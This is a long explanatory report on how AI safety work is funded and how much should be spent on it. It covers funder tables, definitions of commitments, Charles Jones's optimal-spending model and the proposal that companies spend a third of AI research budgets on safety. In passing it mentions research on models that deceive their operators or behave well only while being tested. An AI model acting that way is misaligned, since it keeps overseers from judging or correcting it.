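# How much to commit to AI safety, and how to spend it: standards for donors and research organisations

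## Who pays for AI safety work and what counts as a commitment

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or operators losing control of a system. Technical researchers study how to make models do what their developers intend (alignment), how to understand a model's internal workings (interpretability) and how to limit the damage if a model works against its operators (control). Governance work involves drafting laws and standards and finding ways to check that companies and states comply with them. The rest is fieldbuilding, the recruiting and training of people through courses, fellowships and career grants.

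Grants from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic grantmaker, illustrate the range of work that donors fund. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists early control research at the nonprofit Redwood Research; studies of chip security at think tanks such as RAND; Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release; and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS started as a student side project. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and an opening cohort of five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

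Philanthropists, AI companies and governments pay for AI safety work. No law or accepted rule sets how much any of them should spend, and how much they spend now is also uncertain, especially for the companies.

AI companies contribute mainly by employing safety researchers, and most do not publish the cost. The available estimate, from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey of the field last revised in January 2025, is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The survey multiplied the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture by an average salary, then doubled the product to cover taxes, offices and computing. The doubling was a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. Companies probably spend far more than nonprofits on computing, so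 the estimate was likely too low when it was new, and it is now too old to be a guide to spending in 2026.

Governments publish their budgets, but what the money buys is debatable. British funding goes largely through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and funds research. DSIT, the British science and technology department, allots it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million last year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Its parent agency, NIST, is seeking an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). NIST says the increase is partly meant to speed up innovation and secure American dominance of the market, so an analyst could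 fairly leave some of it out of a safety total.

Some programmes combine government, company and philanthropic funding. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research, in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the total has since reached £27 million for a first 60 projects. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds also back the project.

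### The main philanthropic funders

Philanthropy is the best documented of the three. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for public grant proposals, gave these figures on 1 November 2026.

| Name | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
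| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors it advises, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz, other funds and individuals |
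| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15M | $40M | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10M | Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donors who use the platform |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | A seed grant from its predecessor, and donations |

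The 2025 column comes mostly from grant lists and funders' own totals, while the 2026 column mixes forecasts, targets, ceilings and estimates. SFF expects $64 million to go out after a round that has already closed. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down, and none of its live pages repeat it. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare. Manifund estimated the OpenAI Foundation's figure, starting from the Foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By 1 November the Foundation had published no list of those grants, and across all its programmes it had approved far more than it had paid.

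Forecasts of giving have been both too low and too high. SFF estimated its main 2026 round at $14 million to $28 million, then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived and the announcement is no longer on its website. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but by September Coefficient was on course to triple it.

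### Funders and grantmakers

Many of the organisations in the table give away other people's money. A funder supplies the money, and a grantmaker selects the grants. Coefficient is a grantmaker whose main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It also advises other donors, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million from sources other than Good Ventures across all its causes. Longview mainly advises rich donors. SFF runs a selection process, and in its main 2026 round Tallinn provided $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Moskovitz therefore funds three of the entries in the table (Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons), so a research group with a grant from each has fewer independent backers than its list of supporters suggests.

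The split matters to anyone deciding how much to commit, because a funder can have more money than its grantmakers can place. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, argued that this was already the case. According to the post, a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and if the job stayed empty, that money would usually go ungranted for another year.

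A commenter who had been a temporary grantmaker for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million, and he pointed out that SFF hires part-timers who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the post, replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient. Some could put more money to good use, but below Coefficient's funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar it requires of a grant. Others are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. Only the last of these reasons is a shortage of grantmakers. Doubling Coefficient's staff would not close the gap for a grantee that wants other donors, so Muehlhauser is conceding part of the objection.

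### How the totals grew

Ten years ago, AI safety received very little funding. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects the early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

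By 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, and SFF about $30 million. For 2024 the same survey counted $111.2 million across the whole field, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. These figures are now out of date. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

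It is tempting to divide $1 billion by $46 million and announce that the largest funder grew more than twentyfold in three years. The two numbers do not measure the same thing. The $46 million is an outsider's count of grants in a public database, under a narrow definition of AI safety. The $1 billion is the organisation's own tally of what it has promised across a wider set of programmes. Within Coefficient's own series the growth is still steep: a doubling in 2025, then close to a tripling. Its spending on technical research alone went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. (That this $46 million equals the 2023 total is a coincidence, and an easy one to trip over.)

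### Why totals disagree

Estimates of AI safety funding for the same year can differ severalfold. The survey's total for 2024 is $111.2 million. Coefficient has estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's own commitments for 2024 exceed the survey's total for the entire field.

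Scope explains much of this. In 2025 Coefficient gave $157 million to technical AI safety, $351 million if security and fieldbuilding are included, $409 million if everything on the public lists of two of its funds is counted, and over $1 billion across all causes, including malaria and farm animals. The $409 million in the table includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and some of that may have little to do with AI. The $1 billion beside it for 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, while Coefficient's staff describe a sum of that size as AI grantmaking alone.

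Public databases are also incomplete. On 1 November, Coefficient's list still lacked its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to the new research nonprofit Resolution. The list omitted more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding, too. Together these come to at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million listed for 2026 under Coefficient's main AI fund, so any estimate of the year's grants based on the database will be far too low.

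Double counting has the opposite effect and inflates the total. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so the same dollar can appear in both organisations' rows of the table. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. When it closed in August 2026, it set aside about $2 million for Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund, which each have their own row. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change the overall picture, and the arithmetic supports this. All 13 rows add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. The four organisations that most plainly pass on other people's grants (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) account for $68 million of that. Even if every one of those dollars were a duplicate, they would make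 up less than 4 per cent of the total.

Investments also make commitments harder to count. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms that its policy grants might affect. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Someone adding up commitments could mistakenly count the same money twice, as both AI safety and global health.

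Databases cannot establish how much funders give when those funders publish nothing. Manifund's *Trace*, which gathers records from more than 20 sources, fills such gaps with best guesses and relies mostly on AI to sort grants by cause. It estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million over the fund's life, but can itemise only 9 per cent of that. The largest gap is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which none of these totals include.

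### Four things called a commitment

Broadly, a commitment is a stated intention to provide money, shares, compute or staff, whether or not it is legally binding. But people use the word for anything from a suggestion to money already paid, and much confusion about what funders have done comes from switching between these meanings.

A norm is a proposal about what other people should give. For example, a call for AI companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety is a norm, and it binds only the companies that adopt it.

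A pledge is a funder's promise about its own resources. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million through the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Some pledges depend on other funders. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round on condition that others put in another $10 million. Other pledges are not in cash. NVIDIA's October 2026 pledge to British safety and security research was for computing time valued at $250 million over five years, so it cannot be used for researchers' salaries.

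An approved grant has a named recipient and an amount, but the money may still be years away. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) calls Coefficient's grant to Resolution a commitment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Recipients use the word too. Kairos, a fieldbuilding group, describes $50 million for two years as one of Coefficient's largest commitments of its kind, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* uses "funding commitments" for money from a research nonprofit's several backers. Coefficient has approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Counting the whole sum on approval, as the word "committed" suggests, would make the 2026 total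 overstate what Epoch can spend this year by perhaps $45 million.

A disbursement is money that has reached the recipient. An approved grant may never be disbursed. SFF published its 2026 recommendations on 30 September and withdrew one of them on 3 October over the recipient's public statements. An earlier, faster grant to the same person had already been paid, but the rest of the money will not be. Recipients sometimes have to return even money that has been disbursed. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

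Donor-advised funds fit none of these meanings neatly. Such a fund is an account at a charity, known as the sponsor. The donor puts in cash or shares, cannot take them back, and in the United States normally claims the tax deduction for that year. The sponsor then owns the assets and has the final say over them, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice about which charities to fund and when. US federal law sets no deadline for emptying an individual account. A company founder who moves $100 million of shares into such an account has made an irrevocable gift to charity, which is more than a pledge. But the founder can still recommend grants to a hospital or a museum instead of AI safety organisations, which receive nothing from the account until the sponsor makes a grant to one of them.

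## Estimating how much society should spend

The 13 funders that Manifund lists expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Whether that is too little depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and how much of the danger money can remove. The Stanford economist Charles Jones put numbers on both for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press). He uses "existential risk" to mean the chance that AI kills everyone, either because somebody misuses it, for example to design a virus, or because people lose control of a superintelligent system. He assumes that companies will build such systems and asks only how much to spend on making them safer.

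### The price of a small risk

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure measures what people would pay for small changes in risk. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, states that it does not place a dollar value on individual lives.

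If people value their lives at $10 million, each would pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000 in the United States), but it protects all the years the person has left. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 5 to 6 per cent of GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. In response, Americans cut back their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4 per cent.

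Jones's $10 million is on the low side. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025. The method also has critics inside the government. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on avoided health harms in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines because it thought such values conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Economists at the think tank Resources for the Future replied in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had abandoned decades of expert guidance. But the EPA's complaint is harder to dismiss for extinction by AI, which has no record of data like the one on air pollution and health.

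### From willingness to pay to optimal spending

The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, not the amount they should spend on safety research. If research could only lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would be worth $10,000, and spending more would be a waste.

Some of the large numbers in this literature measure willingness to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a future with risky AI to one in which abundance is certain but people give up a fraction of their consumption every year, forever. Even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimate of the risk, it finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption. That figure is for guaranteed abundance, which no research programme offers.

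Jones's model deals with this by making the risk depend on the amount spent. One decision-maker stands for everyone in the country and cares only about his or her own consumption. In the current period, $t$, the person divides income between consumption and safety so as to get the most from

$$u(c_t) + \bigl(1-\delta(x_t)\bigr)\,\beta V_{t+1}, \qquad c_t + x_t = y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is income, $c_t$ is consumption and $x_t$ is spending on safety. The function $u$ converts consumption into satisfaction (utility). The probability of extinction at the end of the period is $\delta(x_t)$, so the chance of surviving is $1-\delta(x_t)$. $V_{t+1}$ is the utility of the person's life after that period, and $\beta$ is a discount factor, which makes later utility count slightly less than utility now.

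Spending is at its best level when moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would make no difference:

$$u'(c_t) = -\delta'(x_t)\,\beta V_{t+1}$$

The prime marks denote the effect of one more dollar. On the left is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. On the right is the fall in the risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. (The minus sign is there because $\delta'$ is negative: more spending means less risk.)

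Jones then rewrites the condition in terms of $s_t = x_t/y_t$, the share of income that goes to safety:

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \eta \times \delta(x_t) \times \frac{\beta V_{t+1}}{u'(c_t)\,c_t}$$

The first factor, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last factor is the value of remaining life divided by yearly consumption. It is about 180, since $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. If the risk is 1 per cent and $\eta$ is a cautious 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

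For the full model Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk, and he assumes this one:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

$\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. $N$ is the number of people who each spend $x$, $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of their spending, and $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Because $\alpha$ is hard to judge intuitively, Jones sets it by asking what share of the removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate. He calls that share $\xi$, which gives $\alpha N = -T\ln(1-\xi)$, where $T$ is the number of years until the danger arrives. In his baseline, $\delta_0$ is 1 per cent, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are both one half, and $T$ is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and spending a second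 year's would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

### Jones's results

Under his baseline assumptions, Jones finds it optimal to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (baseline) | Lower value | Optimal share of GDP | Higher value | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
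| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life ($10M) | $5M | 8.3% | $15M | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

The optimal amount of spending can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80 per cent of the removable risk, the optimum falls to 12.5 per cent because less money is needed.

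Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk ranged evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, the share that a year's GDP eliminates from 0 to 99 per cent, the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million and the time from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the draws and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent.

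That leaves fewer than 2 draws in 100 between zero and 1 per cent of GDP. Whether the model gives nothing or a huge sum depends mostly on the risk and the effectiveness of spending. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when $\xi \times T \times W$ is below 1, where $W$ is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. At the baseline $W$ is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

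Jones tried two variations. When people also value a future generation as large as the present one, the mean rises to 18.4 per cent of GDP and the share of zeros falls to 15.0 per cent. When the initial risk can be as high as 10 per cent, the mean is 20.7 per cent and the share of zeros is 12.8 per cent.

### Counting the cost for all ten years

These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 to a selfish person, at $10 million per statistical life.

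The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units. Ten years of spending buys ten times as much safety as one year, which is why $T$ appears in the test for zero spending, but it also costs ten times as much. Jones's equation compares the whole decade's benefit with one year of lost consumption. When the full cost is counted, $T$ cancels out and the product falls from 3 to 0.3 (0.42 without Jones's approximations). That is below 1, so the best budget at the baseline is zero. The same working appears in Jones's August 2025 slides, and Gilson (2026), in an interview with him for Stanford's business school, still gives the mean as slightly more than 8 per cent.

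Spending can still be justified after the correction, but the case depends much more on how large the risk is. If the other baseline values stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.4 per cent. The optimum is about 8 per cent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is the 15.8 per cent that Jones reports for a risk of 1 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded. Jones's conclusion still holds for someone who accepts those answers, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent, unless spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes. In the main simulation, the correction would raise the share of draws in which spending nothing is best from a third to more than half.

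A result from computer security supports the lower figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The same ceiling holds for the curve Jones uses. If the risk is 1 per cent and half of it can be removed, the expected loss that spending could prevent is $50,000 a person. The best level of spending is then at most about $18,000 a person in total, or roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year for a decade, however effective the spending is.

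Jones's rough figure of 1.8 per cent also has to be spread over the entire period it covers. It is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 a person. Over ten years, that is $100 a person a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States, which is still about 18 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. The rough calculation yields a positive sum where the full model yields zero because the two assume different returns to spending. In the rough calculation, each doubling of the budget lowers the risk by about 0.7 per cent of its level, so the early dollars reduce it most. On Jones's curve, the first billion is barely more useful than the hundredth. No one has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

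### Whether money lowers the risk

The boldest reading of Jones is a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). It compares his results with world spending on AI safety in 2024, just over $100 million, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Giving has since grown so quickly that the lower multiple is out of date. One per cent of US GDP, about $310 billion, is roughly 170 times the philanthropic total expected for 2026.

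Both multiples depend on the assumption that the spending would reduce risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, which the summary had left out. The paper includes a figure, but Jones chose it rather than estimating it from any record of safety research.

One possible reply is that a government only needs to know how large a reduction in risk would justify the spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion of spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million. A reasonable person could believe that good safety research achieves so small a reduction, but nobody could detect it. A funder would have to argue for it from more visible results, such as whether a technique for catching deceptive models works in tests.

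The commenter also worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. People in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger with badly planned projects, and that much money would pay for more of them. Jones's model cannot represent this, because on his curve extra spending never raises the risk. The model also has no limit on how fast a field can use money. AI safety already has trouble allocating the money it has, as Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers suggests.

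Jones has a partial answer, since his "spending" need not go through grants. The 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was mostly lost economic activity rather than research funding. His slides suggest slowing AI development down, or concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medical research. A country could forgo a great deal of income that way without hiring any researchers. But an argument for giving up 5 per cent of GDP by delaying AI does not justify giving that much to safety organisations, and readers who quote the figure as a funding target for the field confuse the two.

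### Doubts about the size of the risk

Estimates of the risk rest on judgement because there are no observed frequencies to base them on. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should act anyway. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war) into a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. If the danger is constant over time, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

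Shulman and Thornley say the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. This is persuasive for cheap measures with a clear effect, such as better laboratory safety. The threshold is higher for spending whole percentage points of GDP. At Jones's baseline effectiveness it is about 2.4 per cent over ten years, and Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI over a century falls below that, at only about 1 per cent a decade.

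*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. The blog post *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* accepts that society should spend something, but much less than safety advocates want and on different things. Jones's simulations include risks near zero, so his average already reflects this kind of doubt. Sceptics would disagree mainly with how he weights the risks, which he spreads evenly from 0 to 2 per cent. Someone who puts most of the weight near zero would get a far smaller spending figure from the same equations.

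### Who should pay

In Jones's model, one person stands for the whole country, so the decision-maker who pays for safety gets the full benefit. Real people get only a small share of the benefit they pay for. If a dollar of safety work produces a dollar's worth of added survival for Americans as a group, each of the 340 million, including whoever paid, gets about three billionths of a dollar. A selfish person would therefore keep the dollar, and if everyone reasons this way, the work never happens, even when it is worth far more than it costs. Economists call something a public good when people who did not pay for it benefit anyway, and they expect private spending on such goods to be too low.

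Countries have the same problem, as the economist Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a discussion of the paper. She agrees that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as much as Jones assumes. She looked at defence against asteroids, which also protects everyone on Earth. By her estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce by 1.2 in 100,000 the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population within ten years. If so, the government acted as though an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Hardly any country outside Europe and the United States spends anything on asteroid defence.

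Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves, or that voters cannot judge whether spending on a rare danger is adequate. She also points to free-riding. If rich countries pay for alignment research, others can use the results without contributing, and if the United States slows its own AI development, another country might speed up. Her estimate is rough and depends on a guess that the programme halved the danger. It also describes what governments do rather than what they should do. The public-good argument predicts a low figure, so her estimate doesn't refute Jones, but it does make spending of several per cent of GDP look politically unlikely.

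Gilson reports that Jones sees a prisoner's dilemma among AI companies, in which each one thinks that slowing down alone would change little, so all of them race. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to fund safety research. Others would have companies pay directly, for example by giving a third of their research budgets to safety. Either way, customers may bear part of the cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that can find computing power for safety either by serving its customers less or by slowing its work on more capable models. Gan compares the two options by the services that customers lose. If customers can use all the computing that the capabilities work frees once it ends, they lose less when the lab takes computing from them directly than when it delays that work. If they can't use it all, they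 lose less when the lab slows the work.

### What one donor can take from the model

Unlike the decision-maker in Jones's model, donors care about other people. A later extension of the model, by a different author, adds foreign aid as a third use of income. It estimates how much countries value strangers' lives from the consumption they give up to fund aid, then applies the same concern to everyone whom AI safety work might save. This raises the optimal share from Jones's 1.8 per cent to 4 per cent. The unit problem affects both numbers, so the ratio between them is more informative than either. The calibration is also shaky, since governments give aid for many reasons besides saving lives and some have been cutting it.

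For someone who has already decided to give money away, the extension reduces to the familiar rule of funding whatever saves the most lives per dollar. Another commenter on the forum post made a similar point: charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of Jones's $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist correctly replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in their own terms, not ranking charities. The $10 million is what Americans will pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what it costs to save someone else.

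A donor choosing between the two causes therefore faces a stricter test than a government does. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The same amount spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 25 in a million to save as many of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. That is about 85 times the break-even figure for the US government. The more the donor values people who do not yet exist, the smaller the required reduction.

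The public-good argument gives such a donor a reason to expect that AI safety is underfunded, and Jones's model supports the same conclusion if the risk is 5 per cent. Neither gives the value of the next grant. The model uses a single curve for the whole country's spending, so a $1 million grant has the same effect in the model whether it goes to an excellent research group or to one that will produce nothing. The model also does not account for whether another funder would have paid for the work anyway.

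## Setting a share of company research budgets, compute and staff

The public-good problem affects AI companies as well as donors, and one proposed remedy is to ask every company for the same share of its resources. In October 2023 a group of academics proposed a norm of this kind, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Three months earlier, OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of the computing power (compute) it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. People still disagree about whether the company has kept that pledge.

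### The call for a third

The figure comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper that some newspapers treated as an open letter. Its 24 authors released it on 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, as Reuters noted in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023). They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern neural networks, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several leading Chinese computer scientists. No AI company signed, and one co-author liked the fact that industry had taken no part, although the disclosures in a later version list an adviser to Google DeepMind and the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

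The authors asked "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". Verdict, a business technology site, reported this as a third of total R&D, which can be a much larger sum. For example, a company that spends $50 billion a year on R&D, $20 billion of it on AI, would need to spend $6.7 billion on safety and ethical use under the authors' wording and $16.7 billion under Verdict's.

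Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* in May 2024. In this version, the third is meant to cover a list of research problems as well as safety and ethical use in general. Some of the problems concern loss of control, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Others are reducing bias, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations and defending against cyberattacks that use AI. A company could therefore comply with the wording by spending its entire third on fairness and reliability, while doing little about the extinction risk in Jones's model.

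Four of the authors (Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) also convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in October 2023. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes it as a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists to agree on a joint strategy. Zhang said there that governments and AI corporations must "invest heavily" in safety research, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Participants in the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

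The share seems to have become less prominent since then. AGORA, a policy database, summarises the third dialogue's statement in *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The summary lists safety institutes, emergency preparedness and independent research on verification, but no spending share. For the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in 2025, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* highlights misalignment and international cooperation.

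### Whether anything fixes the number

Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too early. They add that safety research makes up only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, and that its problems probably won't go away as models improve. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one on more chips, but that doesn't produce a way to check answers too complicated for people to judge, so researchers have to work on that problem directly.

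All of this supports spending more, but none of it shows that the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half, and the paper contains no calculation. The closest it comes is a remark that a third would be comparable to what companies spend on capabilities (making models more powerful). But a company that gives a third to safety can still give twice as much to capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if the remaining third goes to other work. The publication figures can't settle the number either, because companies publish selectively and a count of papers doesn't measure what the research cost. Going from 1–3 per cent to 33 per cent would be an increase of 11 to 33 times, so the third is best read as a demand for a change of scale.

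A flat share also fits awkwardly with the paper's approach to regulation. Bengio and colleagues want rules that tighten automatically when models reach dangerous capabilities and relax if progress slows. Their budget rule has no such trigger, so it sets the same one-third share for a company that builds translation software as for one that builds autonomous agents. But a share has an advantage over a fixed sum, since the amount grows with the company's research.

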